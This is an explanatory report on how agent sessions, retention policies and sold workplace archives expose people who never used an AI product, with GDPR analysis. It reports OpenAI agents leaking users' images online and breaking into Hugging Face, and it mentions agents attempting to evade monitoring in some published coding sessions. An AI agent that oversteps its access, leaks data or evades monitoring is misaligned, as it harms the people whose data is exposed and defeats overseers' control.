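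The images came from data that OpenAI had stored on its servers for training. Users had put them into ChatGPT from accounts that allowed the company to train on their data. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* that the agents apparently reached the images by opening the company's own training data. The leak therefore did not require an outsider to break in or a model to reproduce an image from memory. The reports do not explain what task the agents were working on or why it led them to upload the files.

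Geo News reported that the users "had authorised" the use of their data, whereas Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, wrote that the images were eligible for training because the users had not opted out. These descriptions can both be true of the same user, because ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on unless a consumer turns it off. Someone who had never opened the settings would therefore count as having authorised the training.

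Before training, OpenAI removes account details and then filters out names, contact details and account numbers. It told reporters that it can no longer link the images to the accounts they came from, but this mostly protects the person who uploaded them. If the tenant had uploaded a photograph of the neighbour at the front door, removing the tenant's account details would leave the neighbour's face in the image, and none of the steps Constantin lists deals with faces. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices also warned that the process may miss some identifying details, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*.

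It is not clear whether anyone shown in the images has heard about the leak. OpenAI declined to say whether the images depicted real people or were AI-generated, so there may be no one to notify. It did notify "dozens" of third parties, but these were organisations, including governments and universities, whose websites or services its agents might have affected. Mills, Oreskovic and Geo News do not mention OpenAI notifying the people in the pictures or the users who uploaded them. If OpenAI really cannot link an image to an account, it would have no easy way to warn the user who uploaded it. A person in the background of someone else's photograph would be even harder to reach.

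The links were unlisted, so a stranger was unlikely to find them, but anyone with the address could open an image. By the time of the announcement, the hosting companies had removed most of the 53, and OpenAI was still trying to get the rest taken down. OpenAI would not say when the uploads happened, except that it was before August, when it tightened security in its research environment after agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Oreskovic notes that it is unclear whether the images were part of that incident.

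The total could still rise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working through petabytes of agent activity logs, and OpenAI expected the review to take months. Mills calls the leak the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

People had put these images into a chat themselves, so the case does not show a leak of tool output, such as files an agent finds in a mailbox. It is still relevant to agent transcripts, because a developer that keeps them for training has to store them somewhere, and the agents that help with its research may be able to open that store. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a group whose researchers have investigated OpenAI's agents, told Mills that a leak from a customer's own agent was also plausible. In his hypothetical example, a business user gives the agent an instruction and the agent then reveals some of the sensitive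 information it has access to.

OpenAI does not train on data from business accounts unless an administrator opts in. A photograph of the doctor's note could therefore end up in the training data if the tenant uploaded it from a personal account, but by default it would not if a lawyer uploaded it from a firm's business account.

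## What developers' documents say about retention and training

OpenAI could train on the leaked ChatGPT images because the people who uploaded them used personal accounts with the training setting on. Other developers also treat personal and business accounts differently, but they vary in how long they keep a session and in what they do with material from a connected mailbox. They set out these rules in terms of service, privacy policies and help pages. These documents are good evidence of a company's commitments but weaker evidence of what happens on its servers. Companies revise them often, so the date of each version matters.

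### Defaults for training

Four days after OpenAI disclosed the leak, Barrett (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots still trained on consumer conversations by default.

The table compares five developers. Its main sources are Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), which covers the coding assistant Copilot. Anthropic's rule on connectors comes from its *Is my data used for model training?*, and OpenAI's is given as the campaign group Privacy International reads it in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*. For Google, *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) summarises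 the company's help pages, and Hively's *Gemini could be poking through your emails* (2026) reports its position on Gmail. The May 2025 entry comes from *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

| Developer | Personal accounts | Business accounts | Mail, files and messages from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The user has to choose (August 2025) | No training on Team or Enterprise data (undated) | Raw connector content is out, but text copied into the conversation is eligible (undated) |
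| OpenAI | On unless the user opts out (March 2026) | Off unless the organisation opts in (March 2026) | Same default as the rest of the account, as Privacy International reads the terms (undated) |
| Google | On for adults unless they turn it off (November 2026) | Terms may differ (November 2026) | Gemini does not learn directly from the inbox (November 2026) |
| Meta | On, with no clear way to opt out (May 2025) | Not covered in the announcement | Private messages are eligible if someone in the chat shares them with Meta's AI (March 2026) |
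| GitHub | On unless the user opts out (April 2026) | No training (April 2026) | Stored private code is out, but code that Copilot processes is eligible (April 2026) |

Opting out usually applies only to future data. OpenAI stops using new conversations for training, and GitHub stops collecting data. A tenant who turns the setting off after the dispute has ended would therefore also have to delete the old sessions to keep them out of training.

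The default matters more for agents that run all the time. OpenAI launched its dots on 29 September 2026 and extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide and to Europe on 2 December. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps a user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests that a dot could notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill or keep looking for apartments that fit a budget. A dot with access to the tenant's mailbox might see each new message from the landlord without a new request.

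OpenAI's general training rules date from March, before dots existed, but they cover its services for individuals as a group. If OpenAI applies them to dots, training is on by default for a dot on a Plus or Pro plan and off for one on a Business or Enterprise plan. The landlord would have no way to tell which kind of plan the dot reading the mail was on.

### How long developers keep a session

Three of the developers give specific retention periods. Google's 18-month default comes from the policies King and colleagues read, and its other periods come from the later summary.

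| Developer | With training on | With training off | After the user deletes a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Five years (August 2025) | 30 days (August 2025) | No use in future training (August 2025) |
| OpenAI, for ChatGPT agent | Until the user deletes it (undated) | No separate period given (undated) | Removal within 90 days (undated) |
| Google | 18 months, which the user can change to 3 or 36 (May 2025) | 72 hours (November 2026) | Chats that a human has reviewed may remain for up to three years (November 2026) |

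Meta told users in 2025 that it keeps information for as long as necessary to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its own or others' interests. GitHub's announcements give no retention period for Copilot data.

The OpenAI row covers browsing history and screenshots as well as text. If an agent opens a mailbox in its browser, a screenshot could include the names and subject lines from every other message in the list, even though the agent needed only one. OpenAI keeps the image unless the user deletes the chat. It does not train on temporary chats, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

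### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until September 2025, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed training on consumer chats only if users had "explicitly opted in", according to King and colleagues. In August 2025, the company announced that it would ask every consumer user whether to allow it. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions from those accounts. It did not cover services under the commercial terms, such as Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and the API, which other companies use to build on the model.

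New users make the choice when they sign up. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October 2025 to respond. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic describes this as giving users a choice, while King and colleagues classify it as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

Users who allow training also accept retention for five years instead of 30 days, though only for new or resumed chats and coding sessions. If the tenant asked one more question in an old conversation about the damp, the new terms would cover that conversation.

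Turning training off does not exclude every session. If the tenant clicks a thumbs-down because the letter sounds too harsh, Anthropic removes the link to the tenant's user ID, stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, and may train on it. If the letter mentions the neighbour's asthma, that detail could become training data too.

The other exception is for conversations flagged for safety. Anthropic's help page says that the company may use them to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces the usage policy. Anthropic's consumer terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, also allow training to "advance our safety research". Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, even if the general setting is on.

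A copy that has entered a training set may be kept for longer than five years. In a separate privacy notice on training, Anthropic gives no fixed retention period for training material. It considers, among other things, how long the models trained on the data remain in service and how long it may need the data to investigate a model's behaviour. It may also reuse the material to train newer models.

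### When connector content becomes conversation

Anthropic excludes "raw content from connectors" from training, including content from MCP servers. These are programs that link models to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The exclusion doesn't apply to material "directly copied" into the conversation.

In the tenant's session, the landlord's fourteen messages arrive through a mail connector, so they should stay out of training in their original form. If the tenant pastes one into the chat, it becomes eligible for training. If Claude quotes the doctor's note in the letter, that passage is probably eligible too, because Anthropic says it may use the entire related conversation. It is less clear whether a summary is eligible. "Directly copied" suggests exact text, but a reply that says the downstairs neighbour has asthma is also part of the conversation. That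 detail could therefore reach the training set even if the note does not.

Whether Anthropic may train on data can also depend on how Claude obtained it. Anthropic says it may train on data from Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser. The same email might then be excluded if Claude fetched it through a connector but eligible if Claude read it in a browser tab. The list of devices on the home network comes from a command run on the tenant's laptop. Anthropic's exclusion mentions only connectors and MCP servers, so it does not clearly cover the entries for the flatmate's phone or the visitor's laptop.

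Data excluded from training can still be stored. Anthropic logs the parameters of connector calls and the responses. Its 2025 announcement applies the five-year retention period to chats and coding sessions and doesn't give a shorter one for connector responses inside them.

OpenAI's terms appear to protect non-users less on personal accounts than on business ones. Privacy International found that ChatGPT may store some data from connected apps in its memory of the user, which carries information between chats. It also found that OpenAI excluded the data of customers such as enterprises and teams from training, while training was on by default for others. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* confirms that, by default, the company does not train on customer data from connected apps in Enterprise workspaces.

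Google's statement that Gemini does not learn "directly" from the inbox leaves a gap similar to the one in Anthropic's rule. When Gemini repeats an email in an answer, that text becomes part of the chat, and Google trains on chats when the activity setting is on.

The French company Mistral AI has a stricter rule. In *Do you use my Connectors data for training?*, it promises never to train on data its assistant accesses through connectors, on any plan, including free ones. Data "accessed through" connectors seems to be a wider category than Anthropic's "raw content", but whether it includes summaries is still open to interpretation.

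### One person shares and others are included

Meta is unusually direct in saying that one person in a chat can make the others' messages available for training. In its announcement about training in Europe, Meta said that it would not use private messages with friends and family. On 27 March 2026, it clarified that it may train on such messages if "you or someone in the chat" shares them with its AI features.

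If the tenant and the landlord argue in a messaging app and the tenant asks Meta's AI to summarise the thread, Meta may then train on the landlord's messages. In a group chat of twelve residents, any one of them could share the other eleven's messages in the same way. Meta offers people in the EU a form for objecting to training, but describes it in its summary as covering their public data. It is unclear whether an objection from the landlord would stop Meta from training on messages that the tenant had shared.

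GitHub may train on the parts of a private repository that Copilot processes while someone works on the code, but not on code "at rest", meaning code that is simply stored there. GitHub says the data it may train on can include code snippets, comments, documentation, file names and the repository's structure. Code written by a programmer who has opted out might therefore still appear in a colleague's session.

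GitHub makes one exception that depends on where the data comes from. In addition to data from business accounts, it excludes interaction data from enterprise-owned repositories. This protects everyone who contributed to such a repository, whoever opens it. An equivalent for correspondence would attach the choice to the landlord's message or the neighbour's file, so that it applied in every account with access to it.

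### The study of six developers

King and colleagues compared these policies in the most detail. They chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates account for nearly 90 percent of the American chatbot market. For each company, they started with the main privacy policy and followed links to related policies and help pages. They also opened accounts to find documents linked inside the chatbots, and collected 28 documents in total.

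The researchers coded the documents by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding. They considered language models too unreliable to use for the analysis. Most of the documents date from May 2025, but the researchers added Anthropic's later change before publication.

According to a study of six developers' documents, all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default while typically excluding enterprise data, which the study calls a two-tiered system. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft listed specific identifiers it removed from chats before training, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. Anthropic and OpenAI now also describe steps to filter or remove personal details.

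The finding about defaults is strongest for the five companies with explicit policies. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot, and their comparison table lists Amazon's default as "not specified". The table also lists Google as offering a clear way to opt out, but the text describes the route as unclear. Google's current activity setting makes this inconsistency less important.

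California's law counts the contents of emails and text messages as sensitive personal information, along with health data and account logins, so an agent connected to a mailbox handles sensitive information even when the messages are mundane. The researchers also found that Google and OpenAI discuss human review of chats. Contract workers at Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they received.

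The study's main limitation is that it relies on policy documents, in which companies often write that they "may" do something without revealing whether they do. It also covers only large American developers and their consumer chatbots, not agents with access to a mailbox. Non-users appear mostly as people whose data is on public web pages or about whom a model might draw inferences, and rarely as people whose data is in someone else's email.

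Later research suggests that longer policies have not solved the problem. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that privacy policies have become much longer, require college-level reading and remain very vague. New products and regulatory action prompted most changes. In *What Users Ask, Policies Miss*, Liu, Huang and colleagues collected 4,994 privacy concerns from 1,531 Reddit discussions about five providers and identified 3,137 gaps between those concerns and the policies. The concerns came from communities devoted to the products, so they probably under-represent people who have never used the products.

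### What users promise about other people's data

Terms for online services commonly require users to warrant, or promise in the contract, that they have the rights and permissions needed to submit whatever they enter. If that promise is false, the company may be able to hold the user responsible.

This works reasonably well for the tenant's own request but is much harder to apply to the landlord's emails. The tenant received them legitimately and could show them to an adviser, but that does not mean the landlord agreed to let a developer store them for five years or train on them. If the warranty requires permission for those uses, the tenant would have to ask the landlord, their opponent in the dispute, before connecting the mailbox. If it requires only that the tenant may lawfully read and forward the messages, the tenant can probably keep the promise, but the promise is then little evidence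 of what the landlord accepted.

Under either reading, the landlord is not a party to the contract. The tenant's warranty can affect who pays for a claim, but it does not amount to the landlord's consent.

The warranty also assumes that the user knows what they are submitting. But the tenant accepted the terms before the neighbour put the doctor's note in the shared folder, and the agent, not the tenant, opened the file. Under Anthropic's rules for connectors, the user authorises Claude to access "your data", and the user's permissions on the outside service determine what Claude can reach. The neighbour gave the residents permission to read the note, so the tenant's agent can read it too.

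Developers' advice to users has the same weakness. OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want reviewed or used. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says the company encourages users not to process personal data with its products. Someone can follow that advice when typing a question, but almost every email contains personal data, so a person who followed it strictly could hardly use a mailbox connector.

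### What a non-user can ask for

Anthropic has a notice for people who are not registered users. Depending on where they live, they may be able to ask what data the company holds about them, get a copy, have it corrected or deleted, or object to its use. They can make requests by email, and Anthropic may ask for proof of identity. Anyone acting for another person must show that they are authorized. Where the GDPR applies, Anthropic promises to reply within a month, which it can extend by two more months if the request is complex.

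OpenAI accepts privacy requests through an online portal or by email. GitHub gives an email address for requests and lists a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests. This is the legal basis it uses for AI development in the European Economic Area and the UK. But GitHub addresses its announcement to users and does not explain what a person without an account should provide in a request.

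A form does not help much if the developer cannot find the person's data. The landlord would have to suspect that the tenant had used an agent and work out which company made it. If the landlord also knew the tenant's account address, staff could look for the session while it was still linked to that account. But the landlord would usually have no reason to know any of this.

Without the account address, the company could in principle search every stored transcript for the landlord's email address or phone number. Searching for a name would be less reliable, because it would miss messages that mention only "my landlord" and return other people with the same name. Either search would also run an automated scan over many unrelated users' conversations. After finding the right session, the company would still have to separate the landlord's data from the tenant's private questions about the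 dispute. Anthropic's notice does not describe how to find a non-user in stored sessions. The company warns that the rights are limited, that requests about training data are complex, and that it may decline them for lawful reasons.

De-identification can make the landlord's data harder to find. When Anthropic removes the link to the tenant's account before training, staff can no longer use that account to find the session. If its filters also remove the landlord's phone number, the text becomes less revealing but loses one of the few details the landlord could use to find it.

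For now, the landlord's fastest route is probably to ask the tenant to turn off training and delete the session. That keeps the session out of Anthropic's future training, but it does not change a model that has already learned from it. The landlord could also ask the tenant for the transcript and check what it contains, though that depends on the tenant cooperating despite their dispute. If a company refuses a request, a person in Europe can complain to their data protection authority.

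### Why developers say they need the data

Developers mostly justify these terms by saying that the data improves their products. Anthropic says that users' sessions will help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning. It also wants to improve its detection of scams and abuse and to flag fewer harmless conversations. OpenAI says that shared content helps its models become more accurate, more capable and safer. Meta wants its models to understand European dialects, local knowledge, humour and sarcasm.

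GitHub gives the most concrete evidence that training on interaction data improves models. It built its first models on public data and code samples written for the purpose, then added interaction data from Microsoft employees. It reports that the newer models produced "meaningful improvements", with users accepting more suggestions in several programming languages. The announcement gives no figures for the improvement, but the result agrees with the gains Cursor measured from its customers' sessions.

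Most of these benefits go to people who use the products. The neighbour gains nothing obvious from a model that writes better letters for tenants, although better scam detection could help people who never open an account. The stated reasons also do not show that developers need a particular non-user's data. A model might learn to handle a tenancy dispute equally well from a session with every name and diagnosis replaced, and none of these announcements compares training on such sessions with training on the originals.

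GitHub's experience suggests that developers can get data from people within their own corporate group. Its early gains came from such data, and it planned to add data from GitHub employees. It argues, though, that outside users would cover a wider range of situations. Developers can also buy records of people's work, which brings in data about colleagues and clients who had no say in the sale.

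## Agent sessions that are published, bought or recorded at work

A training setting covers only what passes through one person's account. Suppose the landlord in the damp dispute had hired a letting agency, and the tenant and the neighbour had both emailed it, the neighbour attaching the doctor's note. If the agency later closed, its owners could try to sell the mailbox for AI training. The sale could go ahead even if the tenant had turned training off everywhere and the neighbour had never used an AI product.

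Demand for such archives arose suddenly in 2025, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a news site's summary of the magazine's article. Labs wanted records of real work as public and synthetic data ran short. Companies still in business can sell such records too, and some programmers publish their agent sessions for anyone to download.

### Archives of closed companies

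SimpleClosure handles final payroll and taxes for startups that are shutting down, and also finds buyers for their data. Its *Turn your startup assets into capital* divides the data into source code and "workspace data", which covers messages, email, documents, designs and work tickets. The buyers include AI labs and companies that build training environments.

Shanna Johnson, who ran the captioning company cielo24, used SimpleClosure to sell 13 years of its records. The records included jokes on Slack and emails about the company's successes and frustrations, according to Forbes' *AI's New Training Data*. Such archives typically sell for $10,000 to $100,000, according to heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, which draws on the same investigation. Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto startup in 2026, received about $25,000 for its code and expected around $15,000 more for its workspace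 data. By October, SimpleClosure's data marketplace had handled more than 150 deals.

Buyers seem to especially value conversation. Surge AI uses purchased data to build "reinforcement-learning gyms", simulated workplaces in which agents practise tasks. Nick Heiner, who leads that work, told MIT Technology Review that a Slack archive with varied, in-depth conversations can be more valuable than another company's messages, mail and calendars combined. An agent in such a gym would presumably open old messages through tools, so the letting agency's emails would reappear as tool output in new transcripts.

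The links between records matter too. 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a report in a Chinese business daily, gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. A ticket records the problem, a Slack thread contains the discussion of its cause, an email gives the solution, and the code repository shows the repair. Together they show an agent how people solved the problem, which a public web page rarely does. The data company Protege told the newspaper that it had handled at least $100 million of data deals in 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

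These prices reflect what buyers expect from the data, not how much it improves a model. No company has released a test that compares training on real workplace records with training on the alternatives. If simulated conversations worked equally well, there would be much less reason to buy real ones.

### Records from companies still in business

Mercor, a company that pairs human experts with AI labs, also buys data from companies that are still operating. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*. In summer 2026, eight days after the AI startup Warmly announced its sale to the software company HubSpot, Mercor wrote to Warmly's founder, Max Greenwald, offering up to $300,000 for internal data, including Slack messages, files and transcripts of staff meetings. Greenwald turned down this offer and several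 similar ones.

Mercor's *Your enterprise data can advance frontier AI* describes the usual procedure. The company supplying the data chooses which systems to include and signs in to them, and Mercor then copies their contents in a single extraction. The copy can include meeting transcripts, document edits, calendar events and activity in message threads. Mercor generally pays more if the company connects more tools. Employees create these records by doing their jobs, but Mercor describes an agreement with the company and does not mention asking its staff. Stenlund (2026), in *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl*, warns that employees may not even learn about the risks.

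Mercor uses pattern matching and generative AI to mask more than 60 types of identifier before it delivers the data. It promises that the masking is irreversible and that no lab sees the raw messages. It also says that the masked data set contains no personal data and so falls outside most personal data regulations.

That conclusion depends on how much the masking removes, and Mercor also promises to preserve "business context and structure". SimpleClosure offers to de-identify records without reducing their value for training. In the letting agency's mail, masking could remove every name, address and phone number and still leave a thread about a landlord who is selling because of a divorce and a downstairs resident whose asthma is worse in the damp. The other residents could probably identify either of them from that thread, although a stranger could not.

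Nearly all the data companies say that no personally identifying information goes into AI models, according to a passage EPIC quotes from WIRED's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*. In the same passage, EPIC's Mayu Tobin-Miyaji says it is "not clear that anonymizing can fully get rid of privacy issues". Masking also cannot protect the raw copy that an intermediary has to process first. Mercor encrypts that copy in transit and logs access to it, but it has already had one data breach and lost Meta's business as a result.

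Developers can also train on agent sessions recorded during real work. In *TRAJLONG*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used sessions from software development and workplace tasks, after replacing sensitive identifiers and excluding sessions with unresolved privacy risks.

### The Spirit Airlines archive

The best-documented sale is of internal data from Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that shut down in May 2026. Google won the data in a bankruptcy auction in August with a bid of $10 million, $2.5 million more than Mercor's. The archive holds an estimated 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, so Google is paying less than two cents per message. TechRadar's *Google's $10 million bid to buy old business data from Spirit Airlines* also lists millions of stored files, about 30 million lines of code, and more than a million time cards. Some of the employee data dates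 back to 1986.

Spirit's owners excluded passenger profiles and frequent-flyer data, but the original agreement had no comparable protection for staff. According to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*, the flight attendants' union learned of the plan from the bankruptcy filings. The union objected in court.

An investment banker for Spirit told the court that the data contained no personally identifiable information, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). The union's lawyer, Charles Rubio, answered that removing names was not enough. In a filing quoted by Gizmodo, he argued that the records could still reveal which crew bases had filed grievances, which employees the airline had investigated, and what staff had said to one another about management or their union.

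The agreement gives some support to Rubio's argument. It let Google choose and pay the firm that would de-identify the data and required that firm to preserve "referential integrity", according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*. This means replacing each name with the same substitute wherever it appears. If a mechanic becomes "Person 4127" in every email, time card and training record, a model can follow a repair from the first report to the finished job. But a former colleague who recognises the mechanic in one message could then find all the mechanic's other records.

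Google promised not to re-identify anyone. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, point out that neither the employees nor their union could enforce that promise, because they were not parties to the contract. Both are lawyers at EPIC, which filed a brief supporting the union. They also warn that being able to sell such data in bankruptcy gives employers a reason to collect more of it while still operating.

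In response to the union's objection, Google agreed to exclude health and medical data, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. It also accepted a review by an independent assessor chosen with the union. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale eight days later and found that the de-identification procedures complied with data protection law (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

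Few people in such archives have a union to negotiate for them. The 80,000 email accounts may include messages from a supplier who emailed Spirit's maintenance staff, or a husband who wrote to his wife's work address. The new safeguards protect these people only to the extent that a process designed around employees also removes their details.

### Sessions that programmers publish

Programmers who publish their sessions at least choose to do so. SWE-chat, a dataset compiled by Baumann and colleagues, consists of coding sessions recorded with a logging tool called Entire.io. Once a developer turns it on, the tool saves each session to a separate branch of the project's repository. If the repository is public and its licence allows redistribution, the researchers' software can find the sessions and add them to the collection automatically.

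*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* describes an earlier release of 5,851 sessions from 205 repositories. By September 2026, the collection had roughly tripled and covered more than 700 repositories. The earlier release is under ODC-BY, an open licence that lets anyone reuse the database if they credit it.

Before releasing agent sessions, Baumann and colleagues run software over every user prompt and agent reply to remove names, phone numbers and email addresses. They use another program to remove credentials, and they don't collect images attached to prompts. In their ethics statement, they do not mention removing names from tool output, where personal data that an agent came across incidentally would appear. More than 45 percent of the tool calls run shell commands, mostly for file and version-control operations. A command that prints a project's history can list the name and email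 address of everyone who contributed. Those details are already public if the repository is, but the contents of a file that the agent opened elsewhere on the developer's computer may not be.

Developers shared the SpecStory sessions less deliberately. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, researchers used GitHub's code search to find session folders that developers had made public, but did not limit the collection to people who had opted in to session sharing. Someone who uploads a whole project could easily publish the chat folder without thinking about it.

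*SWE-WhatIf* gave its 16 participants more control. Its software made the replacements on each participant's computer and showed them to the participant before upload. Participants could therefore catch a colleague's name that the software had missed, although the colleague still had no say. The researchers then ran the software again on their server and collected only the part of each session they needed for the experiment. Participant review would be hard with thousands of sessions, because someone has to look at each one.

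Publishing sessions lets outsiders check them. The research group Transluce examined SWE-chat for misbehaviour by agents and found severe attempts to evade monitoring in 1.9 percent of sessions. Anyone could search the same files for leftover names and passwords, as Mayoral-Vilches did with the security-testing sessions. Nobody outside the deal can check a privately sold archive this way. But people who want to misuse public data can download it too, and removing a session later does not delete their copies.

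### How these routes differ from a consumer's training setting

In every case, someone has agreed to share the data, but that person can speak for only some of the people in it.

| Route | Who gives permission | Whose data may be included anyway | What those people can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session in a consumer account | The user | Correspondents, neighbours, people on the same network | Ask the user to opt out and delete the session |
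| Published coding session | The developer who shares it | Co-authors, colleagues and clients named in files | Ask the developer or the researchers to remove it |
| Closed startup's archive | Usually the founder or chief executive | Former staff, customers, suppliers | Object, if they hear of the sale in time |
| Operating company's records | Management | Current staff and everyone they write to | Raise it with the employer |
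| Bankrupt company's archive | Those managing the bankruptcy, with a court's approval | Former staff and their correspondents | Object in court, most realistically through a union |

A consumer can change a training setting at any time, at least for future sessions, but a sale happens once, and former employees may no longer have any connection with the seller. A buyer that receives only masked records may also be unable to find a particular person's messages to delete them.

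The law also treats the routes differently. A consumer setting is part of an agreement between the user and the developer, whereas a sale treats the records as the seller's property. Most American privacy laws exclude workers, according to Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji. In Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection*, experts said the flight attendants' case raised new legal questions. The judge's approval settles what Google may do with Spirit's data, but other sellers might not face an organised objection or any court hearing.

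SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train its Grok models. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, notes that a failed company in Europe cannot sell data it never had a right to. If the records still contain personal data, the seller and the buyer each need a legal basis under the GDPR, and closing the company does not provide one.

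These sales also weaken the protection that business accounts seem to offer. Under the usual default settings, a letting agency with a business account could use an agent on the neighbour's note without the note entering the developer's training data. But that protection belongs to the agency, which could still sell the email with the note attached.

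## How European data protection law applies to people who never used the agent

Suppose the dispute over the damp is in an EU country, and the developer wants to train on the tenant's session. The GDPR protects the landlord and the neighbour even though neither has an account, because it covers anyone whose personal data a company processes. It protects only living people, so if the landlord were a property company, the law would cover the employee who wrote the emails but not the company.

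The main European guidance on training is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which national data protection authorities agree on common readings of the GDPR. The EDPB adopted the opinion at the request of the Irish authority. According to an EDPB webinar presentation (2025), national authorities must take "utmost account" of the opinion, and a disagreement can lead to a binding decision. The opinion sets out criteria but does not rule on particular products or discuss agents that read a user's mailbox.

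The Board recommends looking at each stage of processing separately. A developer fetches the landlord's emails for the agent, stores them in a transcript and may later train on them, and one of these steps can be lawful when another is not.

### The household exemption

The GDPR exempts what an individual does in a "purely personal or household activity", and its recitals give correspondence as an example. A tenant who uses an agent to answer their landlord probably qualifies. However, the EU's Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. It has refused the exemption to a woman who described colleagues from her parish on a public web page (*Lindqvist*, 2003) and to a homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street (*Ryneš*, 2014).

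Sending emails to one company for help with a reply is closer to asking a friend for advice than to either of these. It is less clear whether the exemption still covers a tenant who also lets the company train on the emails for its own purposes.

The household exemption does not cover the developer. According to the recitals, the GDPR applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, even when the person using those means is exempt. A letting agency that runs an agent on its mailbox is not exempt either.

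### Who is responsible at each stage

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data only on a controller's instructions. The agent can be neither, because only people and organisations can hold either role under the GDPR.

When the agent fetches the emails, the tenant decides the purpose, which is to get a lower rent, and the developer designs most of the means, including how the connector works and how long the transcript is kept. The developer is more naturally treated as a controller, at least for storage, because the tenant is exempt and has little power to change the design, though a lawyer could describe the developer as the tenant's processor at this stage. With a business account, the contract usually makes the customer the controller and the developer its processor. If the letting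 agency had such an account, it would have to justify using an agent on the neighbour's email.

Responsibility for training is clearer, because the developer decides to improve its own product and is therefore a controller for that purpose. A processor also becomes a controller if it starts to use the data for its own purposes.

The letting agency might share some responsibility if it had turned training on. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice considered a shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. It found the shop jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

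### Why the developer needs a basis other than consent

The tenant cannot consent for anyone else, so the developer needs another legal basis for using the landlord's and the neighbour's data. It cannot rely on its contract with the tenant, because that basis requires a contract with the person the data is about. It could ask the landlord for consent, but by then the agent would usually have read the emails, and a landlord in a dispute has little reason to agree.

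The only realistic legal basis left is legitimate interests, which doesn't require consent. The interest can be the controller's or a third party's. When the agent fetches the emails, the developer can point to the tenant's interest in answering them. For training, the developer has to rely mainly on its own interest in improving its product.

### The legitimate interests test

To pass the legitimate interests test, a controller must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

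An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly described, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include developing a conversational agent and improving threat detection, so a company that makes agents should meet this requirement fairly easily.

Necessity is harder to show. The processing must actually serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. The Board compares training with alternatives that would work "just as effectively". But in a footnote, it quotes Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who argued in a 2008 case that an alternative only needs to "perform adequately".

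The choice between these standards could matter for agents. Cursor's training on real sessions brought small gains, which are some evidence that real sessions are necessary if an alternative must be equally effective. The gains are much weaker evidence if an alternative only has to perform adequately, because Cursor already had a working model.

The developer must also justify the amount of personal data it uses. The Board suggests replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones, especially when the real details do not matter to the training, and gives language model training as an example of such a case. The developer would find it hard to justify training on the landlord's real phone number and bank details.

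The last part is a balancing exercise based on the kind and amount of data, who the people are and what could happen to them. Financial details can weigh heavily even though they are not special category data, so the landlord's bank details matter. A benefit to the people concerned can count in the developer's favour, but the neighbour gains little.

### What a non-user can reasonably expect

Much of the balance depends on what people could reasonably expect when the controller collected their data. The EDPB considers whether the data was public, whether the person has any relationship with the controller, where the data came from, and which privacy settings applied there. It uses the term "third-party data" for data that a controller did not get from the person concerned, such as data from brokers or web scraping. The landlord's emails fit this definition because the developer gets them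 through the tenant.

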